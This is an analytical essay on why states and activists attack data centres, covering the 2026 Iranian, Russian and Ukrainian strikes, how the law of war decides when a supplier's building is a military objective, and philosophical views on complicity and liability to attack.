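The action was illegal because the mayor had banned it, and activists also damaged the fence and sprayed slogans on the foundations. Police used batons and pepper spray to control people outside. But trespass and graffiti are much less serious than arson, and most of the day's activity was closer to an illegal sit-in than to an attack on the facility. Nobody was working on the site that Friday, so the occupation can't have delayed construction much, although the builders may have stayed away because of the protest. The reports include no mention of a household losing electricity.

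## Why have states struck commercial data centres?

In 2026 Iran, Russia and Ukraine all attacked data centres from the air, and did far more damage to computing than the European saboteurs had. CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) cites a conservative estimate of 27 wartime attacks by 17 October and adds that more followed. Microsoft reported that Ukrainian government data centres were among the first targets of Russian cruise missiles in 2022, but the best-documented attacks of 2026 hit companies that sell computing and internet services to the public.

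A government at war may strike a commercial data centre because it believes the enemy's forces depend on it, which is a form of functional targeting. It may also be retaliating for a recent enemy strike on the same kind of site, or trying to make the war expensive for the other side's businesses and households. It can act for any of these reasons without blaming the company.

### Iran and Amazon's data centres

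The United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. Before sunrise on 1 March, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third AWS site in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that Iran's Fars News Agency claimed the Bahrain site was a deliberate target.

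Iran's Fars news agency said the country attacked "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. This is an odd reason, because someone who attacks a supplier for complicity, or because an army depends on it, normally starts with a belief about what the supplier does.

The American military ran some of its computing on AWS. Several news organisations reported that during the war the military used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic that runs on AWS, for intelligence assessments and identifying targets. But this does not show that the three damaged buildings hosted military work. AWS declined to comment on Iran's claim, and Kahn wrote that it was not known whether the attacks had affected any military computing.

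RUSI thought it highly unlikely that Iran knew either, because cloud companies don't publish lists of their customers or say where they host each customer's work. That work can also move between sites with little interruption, so even if Iran had guessed correctly, the loss to American or Israeli forces might have been small.

Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* argues that the United States made the Gulf sites targets by using commercial computing for war. The article implies that the AWS sites in the Gulf hosted American intelligence applications, but its evidence is that Claude ran on AWS somewhere. The anarchists who blamed Equinix for the war in Gaza also drew a conclusion about a particular building from a claim about the company. The argument is more convincing as an account of how Iran may have reasoned.

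### Iran's list of companies

After the strikes, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of "legitimate targets" from the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces. It included the offices and infrastructure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. Responsible Statecraft counts 29 technology targets on a list from the Guards and says that only two of the firms were not American. One was G42, an Emirati AI company. *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a March notice covering organisations linked to 18 American companies, among them Cisco, HP and Intel. The reports may refer to different notices or count the same one differently.

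In April, shortly before a truce on the 8th, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, the first phase of an AI campus that G42 is building with American partners. The site wasn't yet operating, so it couldn't have supported the war effort. In October Iran's security chief warned that data centres and undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

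Iran left Chinese-owned data centres in the Gulf alone, as one would expect if it blamed American suppliers for helping its enemy. RUSI offers another explanation, which is that American technology companies drive much of the growth in the US stock market, so hitting them would hurt President Trump's economic agenda as well as the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest. Both explanations fit the choice of American companies, so that choice can't show whether Iran wanted to punish them or to put pressure on the governments that depend on their investment. The inclusion of G42 suggests that taking America's side was enough to put a company on the list.

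### What did the Gulf strikes cost?

The strikes disrupted banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. In September AWS concluded that it could not restore the data and resources held only at two of the damaged facilities. It said that most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* describes the same update in terms of availability zones, the separate groups of data centres that make up an AWS region. AWS had permanently lost the customer data in one UAE zone and in every Bahrain zone, and after six months it was still recovering data in two other UAE zones. Losing the data in every Bahrain zone is surprising if, as RUSI reported, debris damaged a single site there on 1 March.

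Gulf states had passed laws requiring sensitive public data to stay inside their borders, to protect it from foreign control. When cloud companies advised customers to move their data elsewhere, some government bodies legally could not.

The effect on investment is harder to measure. Responsible Statecraft says insurance has become much more expensive and investors want higher returns to cover the risk, but gives no figures. Pure DC, a British data-centre developer, paused decisions on expanding in Abu Dhabi. The investment firm Brookfield said it would go ahead with a $20 billion AI partnership in Qatar.

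The UAE is also reconsidering its AI campus, six people told Reuters in September (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). The campus was to be a single 10-square-mile site drawing five gigawatts of power. Most of it will now probably be spread across several sites around the country, with defences against air attack, although the $30 billion first phase should continue with some changes. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a decision or what the revision would cost.

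If Iran mainly wanted to make the Gulf look risky to investors, it had some success. There is no comparable evidence that the strikes weakened the forces bombing Iran.

### Russia and Ukraine

Russia stepped up its strikes on Ukrainian data centres and telecommunications in mid-September 2026. On 25 September it hit a building in Kyiv that housed a Datagroup data centre, but the company kept its services running from backup sites. A strike the next day shut down a Cosmonova data centre and interrupted several television channels, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026).

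The Russian Defence Ministry gave a military reason for striking two other companies' data centres in Kyiv, saying that they had provided fast internet to Ukraine's armed forces, according to Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026). On 6 October the ministry said that Russia had hit four more data centres used to benefit the Ukrainian military, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russia Hits Data Centers in Major Ukrainian Cities* (2026).

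Ukrainian soldiers could plausibly have used these networks, since armies often rely on civilian internet providers, but the ministry's word is weak evidence. NV's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* reported that the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, thought the Kremlin was looking for "alternative defeat mechanisms" after setbacks on the battlefield, with the broader aim of weakening Ukraine's economy.

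Ukraine struck back in October. Between the 8th and the 11th, its drones hit three of the six data centres belonging to Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine along with payment, taxi and cloud services. On 14 October Ukraine hit a data centre owned by Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and on 18 October it hit one serving the social network VKontakte.

Kyiv called its strikes on Yandex data centres a response to Russian strikes on Ukrainian ones. The timing supports this, but Benson (2026), in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, also places Kyiv's strikes in a months-long campaign against infrastructure vital to Russia's largest businesses. Ukraine had already hit oil refineries and the warehouses of online retailers, so it might eventually have struck data centres even if Russia had never attacked Ukraine's.

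Fire Point, the Ukrainian company that made the drones used in the second Yandex strike, emphasised the data centre's size in its announcement, which is consistent with an economic aim. By contrast, the Ukrainian General Staff described that day's other targets, such as a plant making components of cruise-missile fuel, by their connection with missiles, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026).

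Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, came closer to alleging complicity when he said the strikes had reduced hatred and provocation on social media by leaving fewer bots, or automated accounts. Cybersecurity experts had reported that Russian bot traffic fell to 49 per cent of its usual level, but others soon disputed the link to the strikes. Zelensky was also describing a benefit after the fact, so his remark is poor evidence that Ukraine chose Yandex because it blamed the company for the bots.

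### What happened to Russian users and computing?

People across Russia couldn't order taxis, make payments or open their email. One said on social media that all their money was with Yandex, so they had none for food. The outages also affected glucose monitoring services for people with diabetes. Users in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan couldn't order taxis or meals (Meduza, *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers*, 2026). Commercial courts reportedly cancelled or postponed sessions (Fortune, *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'*, 2026).

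By November Yandex had restored access to 97.16 per cent of the customer data in its cloud. It said the remaining 2.84 per cent was permanently lost because the strikes had wrecked the equipment and the customers had no backups on the platform. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) gives an estimate of roughly 100,000 terabytes lost, which journalists based on the company's 2025 results. Yandex didn't say how much data it had lost or how many customers were affected. On 11 October it changed its user agreement to disclaim liability for damage by drones and missiles, which leaves more of the cost with those customers.

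The sites hit in October held about 11 per cent of Russia's data-centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Most services were back by 11 November, but full repairs could take up to six months. Yandex withdrew its revenue forecast for the year.

The damage to Russian AI is less certain. All three of Yandex's supercomputers, which it uses to train AI models, were in data centres that Ukraine hit. The company later moved them, so they evidently survived at least in part. Any ruined chips would be hard to replace, because the machines use Nvidia processors that Western sanctions prevent Russia from buying openly.

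Sberbank told reporters that the strike on its data centre hadn't disrupted any of its services. Some Russian commentators took this as a sign that the bank protected its sites better than Yandex did, according to KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*. But there may have been few services to disrupt, because the Council on Foreign Relations describes the site as still under construction.

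Sberbank estimated that Russian AI was already up to nine months behind the leaders, while a Kremlin-aligned university estimated three to five years. Sberbank has a commercial interest in the smaller estimate. If the larger one is right, the strikes would make little difference to international competition in AI, but they could still hurt Russian companies that have no access to foreign computing.

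The two wars also show how much politics affects whether customers can replace a data centre. Most AWS customers could switch to data centres in another country, and Ukraine had put critical data on servers in allied countries. Customers in Russia had fewer options because a law meant to keep foreigners from controlling Russian data requires companies to store it in Russia. *Ukrainian Drone Strikes Send Russian Companies Searching for Data Centers Abroad*, published by the Ukrainian government-run outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that some Russian companies began looking for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus after the October strikes.

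### Which reasons fit the strikes?

| Strikes | Complicity | Military dependence | Retaliation | Economic pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran on AWS | Possible, since Iran singled out American companies | Weak, since Iran said it was still trying to learn what the sites did | Likely as a reason to attack the Gulf, but not for choosing data centres | Likely |
| Russia on Ukrainian data centres | Little sign of it | The stated reason, and plausible | Not part of the stated reason | Likely |
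| Ukraine on Russian data centres | Weak, since the remark about bots came afterwards | Not part of the stated reason | The stated reason, and the timing fits | Likely |

Economic pressure is the only reason that is likely in all three rows, but no government gave it as its main justification. The law of war protects civilian property but allows attacks on military objectives, so a government has a motive to stress the enemy's use of a site whether or not it has evidence of that use.

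Iran's strikes come closest to complicity-based targeting. If AWS's military contracts were the real grievance, Iran might have spared the company had it given them up. But an American company with billions invested in the Gulf would still have been a good target for anyone trying to scare off investors. The Yandex case is clearer because, if Kyiv's explanation is true, only the Russian government could have removed the reason for the strikes, by ending its own attacks.

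### How does a state reason differently from a clandestine group?

States and small groups both tend to attack targets within their reach. Iran, for example, could send drones to the UAE far more easily than to the United States. States and small groups also publish target lists and threats to frighten companies they haven't attacked, and a defence ministry's announcement deserves the same caution as an anarchist communiqué.

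The Berlin arsonists apparently didn't do enough damage to make computing scarce, but a state can. Yandex had practised shutting down one data centre and shifting its work to the others, but Ukraine hit three of them within four days. A state can also strike again after the repairs.

A state has less need than an activist group to persuade anyone that the company is guilty. SHAC had to convince volunteers that Huntingdon's suppliers shared the blame, because those who didn't believe it would stay at home, whereas a drone unit follows orders. The government giving those orders may see the company mainly as a way to hurt another government, in which case the company's conduct hardly matters.

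This changes what a supplier can do to make the attacks stop. When a company gave in, SHAC could only ask its supporters to leave that company alone. A state can more reliably promise to stop attacking, because it commands its forces, and the April truce did suspend the strikes in the Gulf. But governments make such deals with each other, and a cloud company may have no say in them.

The distinction between attacks by states and attacks by groups is less clear when a state hires an arsonist. On 18 October 2026 someone tried to set fire to a data centre in Vilnius, and Lithuania's prime minister blamed Russia. CEOBS thinks the more likely target was equipment there for Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukrainian forces use. In *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, OBrien (2026) expects more attacks on data centres in conflicts short of war. A hired arsonist may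 only want the money, in which case investigators would learn little from the arsonist's beliefs about why the site was chosen.

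## When does the law of war let a supplier be attacked?

Under the law of war, also known as international humanitarian law, a data centre's value to enemy forces is normally the only thing that can justify attacking it. Whether the supplier deserves blame makes no legal difference.

The law of war applies only during an armed conflict. According to *Expert Q&A*, a guide from the American legal website Just Security, a conflict between states exists once they start fighting, whatever their leaders call it. Fighting between a government and an organised armed group can also count as armed conflict. A few arsonists in peacetime Berlin fall far short of that threshold, so ordinary criminal law governs what they did. Even in wartime, a civilian who burns down a supplier's factory out of conviction has no soldier's right to fight and can go to prison for the arson.

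The law of war binds both sides equally, even if one started the war illegally, so a just cause doesn't allow an army to attack more targets. Activists who attack suppliers, however, usually justify their attacks by arguing that the war is unjust.

### What makes a building a military objective?

Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, limits attacks to military objectives. A building qualifies only if it makes an "effective contribution to military action" by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances of the time. All other buildings are civilian objects, which nobody may target.

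Iran, Israel and the United States never joined the protocol. But Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt note in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* that states universally accept the definition as customary law, so it binds all three countries anyway.

A warship is a military objective by its nature, and a bridge may be one because of its location. A commercial building nearly always has to qualify by its use (what the enemy does there now) or its purpose (what the enemy intends to do there). Its contribution to military action has to be real but can be indirect, as when a depot stores fuel for army lorries.

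The advantage gained from an attack must be military. Schmitt explains in Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* that political, economic and psychological gains don't count, nor does pushing the enemy towards negotiations. But the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission described pressure to end a war as a clear military advantage. Schmitt rejects that reasoning, and he seems right to, because it would let an army bomb almost anything the other side's public valued.

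An attacker also has to assess each building separately, and can't treat the enemy's whole energy sector, or a whole company, as one military objective. A military building can also become civilian again. On the first day of the war in Iran, a missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab. The school had been a Revolutionary Guards facility many years earlier, but that didn't make it a lawful target.

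### Why isn't a contract with an army enough?

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all supply the US military under a contract called the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability. Klonowska and Schmitt argue that such a contract doesn't turn a company's buildings into military objectives. The particular building must be serving the military, or the attacker must have good reason to expect that it will.

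Holding government data may not be enough to make a data centre a lawful target. Klonowska and Schmitt give the example of a data centre that holds only personnel files on park rangers who work for the US Army Corps of Engineers, and so would make no effective contribution to military action. But a company with no defence contract could own a building that is a lawful target if a tenant processed intelligence there for an army.

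American rules make it less likely that the Gulf sites held US military data, because contractors must store such data in the United States or on Defense Department premises unless an official authorises another location. Armies have more reason to run AI nearby, because distance slows a system's responses. If any army was using the Gulf sites, Klonowska and Schmitt think it was more likely to be running AI there than storing files.

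Timing also matters for AI training. The Intercept asked the legal scholar Ioannis Kalpouzos about a data centre that had helped to train Claude, the model that American forces reportedly used against Iran. He said that past training wouldn't make the site a target, but that current work there to improve the model for military operations, such as teaching it to classify objects, could make it one.

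Under the prevailing view, an attacker that isn't sure how the enemy uses a building must presume the building is civilian. The US Defense Department adopted this position fairly recently. Its 2016 manual denied that any such legal presumption existed, according to Defence Connect's *Presumed civilian status added to US Law of War*. The department revised the manual in July 2023 and added a section on verifying targets, according to the Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023).

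No attacker can be completely certain, and the law sets no required percentage of certainty. Klonowska and Schmitt say how much doubt is acceptable depends on the value of the target, the chance that the attack will work, and the harm to civilians if the attacker is wrong.

This standard is hard to apply to cloud computing because outsiders can't see what a given building is processing, as Buzatu notes in *Bombing Clouds* (2026). León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that providers may not know either.

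Buzatu argues that an army's use of a site shouldn't be ignored just because civilians use it too, and that a military connection doesn't always make a site military. But a strict presumption that sites are civilian would in practice protect many shared data centres that armies do use, because the enemy couldn't prove the military use. It could also reward an army for hiding its work among civilian customers.

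### Can an army attack a supplier for the money it earns?

In its manual, the US Defense Department reads the first part of the test broadly, to include contributions to the enemy's "war-fighting or war-sustaining capability". On the widest interpretation, an army could lawfully bomb an oil terminal that supplies no fuel to enemy forces, because its exports help pay for the war.

*There may be legal basis for striking parts of Iran's electrical grid* (2026), an April blog post from Duke University, defends the broad view. It cites an estimate that the Revolutionary Guards control about half of Iran's economy, and concludes that power stations serving their businesses could be military objectives. It also argues that criticism of this approach has faded since Ukraine began attacking Russia's oil industry.

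Schmitt, however, writes in an article published three months later that most states and commentators still reject the idea that revenue is enough. Nearly every productive business helps to sustain a country at war, so the definition would exclude very little. It is also hard to call the advantage "definite" when lost revenue affects the army only through markets, national budgets and decisions about what weapons to buy.

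The American position may be narrower than its critics think. Casey Biggerstaff, an American military lawyer, argues in Just Security's *Targeting Enemy Logistics* that the United States has in practice looked for a discernible causal link between a target and the enemy's military action. When American forces bombed Iran's Kharg Island, they hit mine and missile stores but spared the oil installations. Biggerstaff concedes that they may have spared the installations only to avoid an economic crisis.

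The same rules apply to everyone, so a broad definition would also expose the companies of the country that favours it. The largest American technology firms pay a great deal of tax, so if financing a war were enough to make a company a lawful target, an enemy could claim a right to bomb their data centres without showing that any soldier had used them.

### What if civilians use the same building?

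A dual-use object serves military and civilian users at once, though the Marzahn saboteurs used the term more loosely. Once an army's use of a building meets the two-part test, the building is a military objective, even if nearly all its other users are civilians.

An attack on a legitimate military target can still be unlawful. Mike Waltz, the US ambassador to the United Nations, told CBS that "commingled" infrastructure used to move military hardware was "absolutely a legitimate target". Just Security's *On Ambassador Waltz's Defense of Potential Law of War Violations* argues that this is only partly correct, because an attacker must consider more than the target's status.

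The attacker must also obey the rule of proportionality. It may not attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and property damage would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage it anticipates. A strike on a senior commander can justify more harm to bystanders than a strike on an ordinary soldier, but the law has no formula for how much more.

Lawyers disagree about whether the loss of civilian servers inside a targetable data centre counts against attacking it. The United States and Israel say it doesn't, because they treat an indivisible building as a single military objective. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes this law, thinks it does. Under both views, the attacker must count harm to people in the building and to neighbouring civilian property. If an army uses only one of several separate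 buildings on a site, the others remain civilian.

The attacker must also consider foreseeable indirect harm. If patients might die because a hospital lost its records system, their deaths count. According to Klonowska and Schmitt, the failure of a banking app counts only if it leads to physical harm, such as severe hunger. The rule therefore gives little weight to most of the disruption that people in the Gulf reported in March, when payments and deliveries stopped. Lawyers haven't settled whether data is itself an object whose loss counts.

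Attackers must also take all feasible precautions. They have to check what the target is and consider whether another target, time or weapon would give them the same advantage with less harm to civilians.

The side using the data centre must also do what is feasible to protect civilians under its control from the effects of attacks. Klonowska and Schmitt say this could mean keeping military work out of commercial data centres, housing it in separate facilities or, failing that, separating it from health and banking data. South Korea built a dedicated centre for its defence data, and Amazon sells the Pentagon self-contained units that can run apart from civilian systems.

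Moffet and Travers, in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, compare shared data centres to munitions factories in residential areas and argue that states must physically separate military and civilian work. Their position goes further than the rule, which requires only feasible steps and lets a state consider its military needs. Hickey, Glick and colleagues (2026), in *In the Line of Fire*, warn that many companies can't currently separate the work, especially when an army buys the same product as everyone else. Software can keep military and civilian files apart on shared machines, but it can't protect the civilian files if the machines catch fire.

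If a state fails in these duties, its enemy must still follow the rules on attacks.

### When could staff lose their protection?

People who work for a supplier are normally civilians, even if their building is a military objective. An attacker must count their likely deaths and injuries when judging whether an attack is proportionate, but the attack can be lawful even if the attacker expects it to kill some of them.

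An army may target a civilian only while that person takes a direct part in hostilities. Hickey and colleagues set out the ICRC's three conditions for direct participation, all of which must be met. The act must be likely to harm a side's military operations or capacity, or to hurt people or damage property that the law protects. It must cause that harm directly, or be part of a coordinated operation that does. It must also be specifically designed to support one side at the other's expense. The ICRC (2008) described its guidance as its own interpretation of existing law, so it isn't binding on states.

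An engineer who repairs a data centre's cooling system doesn't meet these conditions, and neither does a worker in a chip factory, because general war production is too remote from any particular attack. A programmer who sits with a targeting unit and adjusts its software during a strike is much more likely to meet them. Cases between these are harder to judge. Hickey and colleagues warn that an aggressive enemy might make the same accusation against employees who refine AI models for identifying targets, even if they work far from the fighting.

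*Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), raises the possibility that armies will need company engineers near the front to maintain equipment. Their work might not count as direct participation in hostilities, but they would be in more danger from attacks on the soldiers around them.

### How would the test apply to three suppliers?

In the first invented case, an army rents two of the forty server halls in a commercial data centre and runs software there that selects targets for its artillery every night. The software makes an effective contribution to military action, and stopping it would offer a definite military advantage. If the halls form one building, then under the usual view all forty are part of the military objective. The attacker would then have to weigh the harm to staff and to anyone who relied on the other halls for medical care.

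Suppose a copy of the software runs in another city and can take over within a second. UNIDIR says that backups don't affect whether the advantage is definite. Klonowska and Schmitt agree that the building would remain a military objective, but think the smaller advantage would justify less harm to civilians. Even their view may be too permissive, because it is hard to see what "concrete and perceptible" advantage the attacker would gain if the artillery wouldn't miss a single target. The building would become civilian again if the army moved out for good.

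The second case is a factory that makes general-purpose chips for cars, telephones and washing machines. Some of the chips end up in military drones. Schmitt discusses a similar problem in writing about Ukraine's strikes on two Russian retail warehouses in July 2026, which killed eight workers. President Zelensky said the warehouses supplied parts for drones. Schmitt writes that a stock of ordinary components would be civilian if no military buyer had yet bought or reserved it, but that a warehouse regularly sending parts to military users could qualify as a military objective.

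By that reasoning, the chip factory is civilian if drone makers only buy its products on the open market and the attacker can't show any regular military supply. A standing order from a drone maker would meet the first part of the test, even if the order took only 5 per cent of the factory's output. The attacker would still need to show that losing those chips would hamper the enemy. If the drone maker could easily buy them elsewhere, the military advantage of an attack would be small and could justify very little harm to the factory's workers.

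In the third case, a power station supplies a city of a million people and an air base that launches daily bombing raids. The base takes only 3 per cent of the electricity, but the station can still be a military objective, because the size of the civilian share doesn't affect its status. A nuclear power station would have extra protection because an attack could release radiation.

Proportionality is the main difficulty. An attacker might expect five hospital patients to die on the first day and 200 people to die from contaminated water over the next two months. The US Defense Department's manual says that attackers needn't consider remote harms, and the Duke post argues that deaths count if they would come "very soon" after the attack. Schmitt would include any deaths the attacker could reasonably foresee, so it would have to weigh all 205. Under the US manual, it might weigh only five.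 Either way, it would have to consider a more limited operation against the base itself.

### Were the strikes on Amazon's data centres lawful?

No public evidence shows that any army was using the three Amazon sites in the Gulf. Klonowska and Schmitt conclude that the strikes were unlawful if the sites had no current or planned military use, but that outsiders don't know enough to reach a final judgment. Buzatu and UNIDIR also accept that a data centre can be a military objective, but neither found anything to establish that these were.

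Iran said it attacked the data centres to find out what they did for the enemy. That weakens its legal case, because an attacker has to establish this before attacking. Klonowska and Schmitt think it more likely that Iran suspected military use and attacked without being sure.

Moffet and Travers go further and call the strikes "likely war crimes". They argue that an attack could be indiscriminate even if an army was using the servers, because a drone can't destroy military servers and spare civilian ones beside them. They draw on the Tallinn Manual, an expert guide to the law on cyber operations, which discusses attackers who could have used a more focused cyber weapon. That reasoning applies less clearly to an attacker with only drones. If the building was a military objective, proportionality is a better test for the harm to its civilian users. To prove a war crime, a prosecutor would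 also need evidence of what the commanders knew and intended.

SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Lebanon, says data centres shouldn't be lawful targets at all. But it also urges governments and companies to take precautions so that data centres don't become lawful targets, which implies that they can. Its position makes more sense as a proposal for stronger protection than as a description of current law.

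RUSI thinks Iran's strikes fitted an effort to restore deterrence and impose economic costs. Biggerstaff, writing about Iran's wider attacks on Gulf infrastructure, says that political and economic harm isn't a military advantage. A mixed motive wouldn't make a strike on a military objective unlawful, but Iran can't use the economic damage to make up for missing evidence that the target was a military objective.

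Iran's published target lists don't strengthen its legal case either, because naming a site doesn't show that an army uses it. SMEX cites a Euronews report that Iran chose most of the sites on one list for their role in developing AI or coordinating cloud services. Neither is a military use in itself. The unfinished Stargate campus could be a lawful target only if Iran had reliable evidence of a planned military use.

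American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran around 5 March. SMEX mentions reports that one had links to the Revolutionary Guards. If the Guards were using it for military work, it would be easier to justify as a target than the Amazon sites. Moffet and Travers found too little information to judge.

Retaliation provides a legal basis for an attack only in very limited circumstances. A reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act meant to make an enemy stop its own violations. Under the strict conditions Schmitt lists, a state must first demand that the violations stop, try other means, give a warning, get approval at a very senior level and respond proportionately. It may act only against the state responsible, so Iran couldn't punish the UAE for something the United States had done. Russia and Ukraine have both joined the protocol, which forbids reprisals against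 civilian objects altogether. The Yandex strikes, which Kyiv described as a response to Russian attacks, were therefore lawful only if each data centre was a military objective in its own right.

Whether Iran had any right to use force against the UAE is a separate question, governed by the United Nations Charter. A strike could comply with the rules on targets and still be part of an illegal war.

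Amazon would probably struggle to recover its losses from Iran in any case. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) cites a British telegraph company whose undersea cables the US Navy cut in 1898, during the Spanish-American War. In 1923 an international tribunal refused the company compensation, partly because its agreements with Spain required it to carry official messages. The tribunal considered the cable cutting a legitimate act of war, so the ruling would help Iran less if the strikes on Amazon were unlawful. Even then, Amazon would need a court that could hear its claim and Iranian assets it could seize.

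## Can helping to cause a harm make a supplier's property fair to attack?

Moral philosophers give a supplier's guilt far more weight than the law of war does. But most of them have asked when guilt makes it permissible to kill someone, whereas many saboteurs say they want to damage only property. A factory has no rights, but its owners have a right that other people leave it alone. A defender of sabotage has to show that the owners lose this right by supplying people who commit a grave wrong, or that something more important outweighs it.

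### What makes a supplier complicit?

On the common-sense view, people are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it and could have controlled whether it happened. As Levine explains in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, the philosopher Christopher Kutz saw a problem with this view, because members of a group can do terrible things together even when no one member's part makes a difference. Kutz discusses the Allied airmen who firebombed Dresden in 1945. The city would probably have burned just the same if any one of them had stayed behind.

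Kutz (2010) argues in *Complicitous Accountability* that anyone who intentionally takes part in a wrong is accountable for it in some form. He thinks the airmen he discusses should feel regret and examine their own conduct, but should not be charged with homicide. So a person can be complicit in Kutz's sense without anyone having a right to attack them.

The owner of a motor factory is a harder case than an airman, because he may intend only to sell motors. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, argues for widening Kutz's principle to include people who take part knowingly. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, count people as complicit if they voluntarily contribute to someone else's wrong, know about it, and either know that they are contributing or have no good excuse for not knowing. People can meet these conditions without joining in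 anything or wanting the wrong to happen.

Lepora and Goodin argue that an accomplice's blame depends on how bad the wrong is, how responsible the accomplice is for the contribution, how much it contributes to the wrong, and how far the accomplice shares the main wrongdoer's purpose. Reagle's *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* lists narrower factors within these four, such as knowledge, centrality and reversibility. Lepora and Goodin assess centrality by considering the different ways the wrong could happen and asking how many of them would require the contribution. Three invented suppliers to an army show how a supplier can rank high on one factor and low on another.

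| Factor | Maker of a missile's custom motor | Maker of general-purpose chips | Company renting out a satellite link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | High, if no other motor fits | Low, if many other chips would do | Depends on whether the army has another link |
| Knowledge | Knows what the motor is for | May not know who the final buyer is | Knows the customer, but perhaps not the messages |
| Shared purpose | Perhaps only profit | Almost certainly none | Perhaps only profit |
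| Reversibility | Can stop the next delivery but can't recall motors already fired | Can't recall chips it has sold | Can end the service at any time |

The satellite company's power to end the service could count for or against it. Its contribution is easier to undo than the motor maker's, but once it learns of the wrong, it chooses to keep contributing every day it leaves the link on.

Other considerations can also outweigh this kind of blame. An aid agency that feeds a refugee camp controlled by killers may knowingly help the killers and still be right to stay. In *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, Mellema (2016) takes the stricter view that an accomplice's contributing action is always blameworthy.

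### Whom may soldiers attack?

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer distinguished workers who make what soldiers need to fight, such as shells, from those who make what soldiers need to live, such as bread. He thought an army could attack munitions workers in their factory but not at home. He thought it could not attack bakers anywhere, because soldiers would need to eat even if there were no war.

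This matches most people's intuitions, but it is hard to defend as an account of who contributes to a war. An army without food may stop fighting sooner than one without new shells. Fabre (2009), in *Guns, Food, and Liability to Attack in War*, argues that the type of goods doesn't settle the matter. Her test is whether a person's contribution to an unjust war is significant enough to make them liable to attack, and most individual workers, in bakeries and arms factories alike, don't meet it. Yet a factory's combined output may be very significant even if no single worker's share is.

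In *Individual Liability in War* (2012), Jeff McMahan argues that the morality of war follows the same principles as individual self-defence. In his view, people who are morally responsible for an unjust threat become liable to attack, which means they lose their right not to be attacked. A soldier resisting an invasion keeps that right, while a civilian who helped to start the invasion may lose it. McMahan's example is the United Fruit Company, whose executives persuaded the US government to organise a coup in Guatemala in 1954. The new regime returned land that the previous government had nationalised. He thinks the executives were at least as responsible for the killing as the soldiers who did it.

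He argues, however, that most civilians bear so little responsibility that military force against them would be disproportionate, and that attackers can rarely identify the exceptions. He would also keep the general ban on attacking civilians, because soldiers on every side tend to think their own cause is just. But he allows that taxpayers might be liable to some economic sanctions. Responsibility too slight to justify violence against a person may therefore be enough to justify a financial loss.

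Seth Lazar argues that McMahan can't easily protect civilians on the ground that they contribute little, because many soldiers also contribute very little. Bazargan (2013), in *Complicitous Liability in War*, cites a disputed estimate that only 15 to 25 per cent of Allied riflemen in the Second World War fired at an exposed enemy when they could. If such small contributions make soldiers liable to attack, many civilians are liable as well. If they don't, an army fighting a just war can hardly fight at all, since it can't tell which enemy soldiers contribute more. Lazar describes just war theory as a position between pacifism and the view that morality doesn't apply in war, and his dilemma suggests that McMahan's account can't maintain that position.

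In *Sparing Civilians* (2015), Lazar argues that killing civilians is generally worse than killing soldiers, even in an unjust cause. Civilians are more vulnerable, and someone who kills them runs a greater risk of killing an innocent person. Attackers also usually kill civilians to put pressure on somebody else. Much of this would apply to an attack on a supplier, though with less force if the attack harmed only machines.

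Helen Frowe holds more civilians liable to attack than McMahan does. According to the publisher's summary of her book *Defensive Killing*, she argues that civilians who intentionally contribute to an unjust war are liable to attack by soldiers fighting a just one. Critics reply that a supplier is less responsible because other people decide how to use the goods. Frowe asks them to imagine ten people passing logs along a line to a fire that will kill someone trapped in a house. The person at the back seems as responsible as the one who throws the logs on, and their responsibility would be the same if everyone stood in a circle and threw their own logs.

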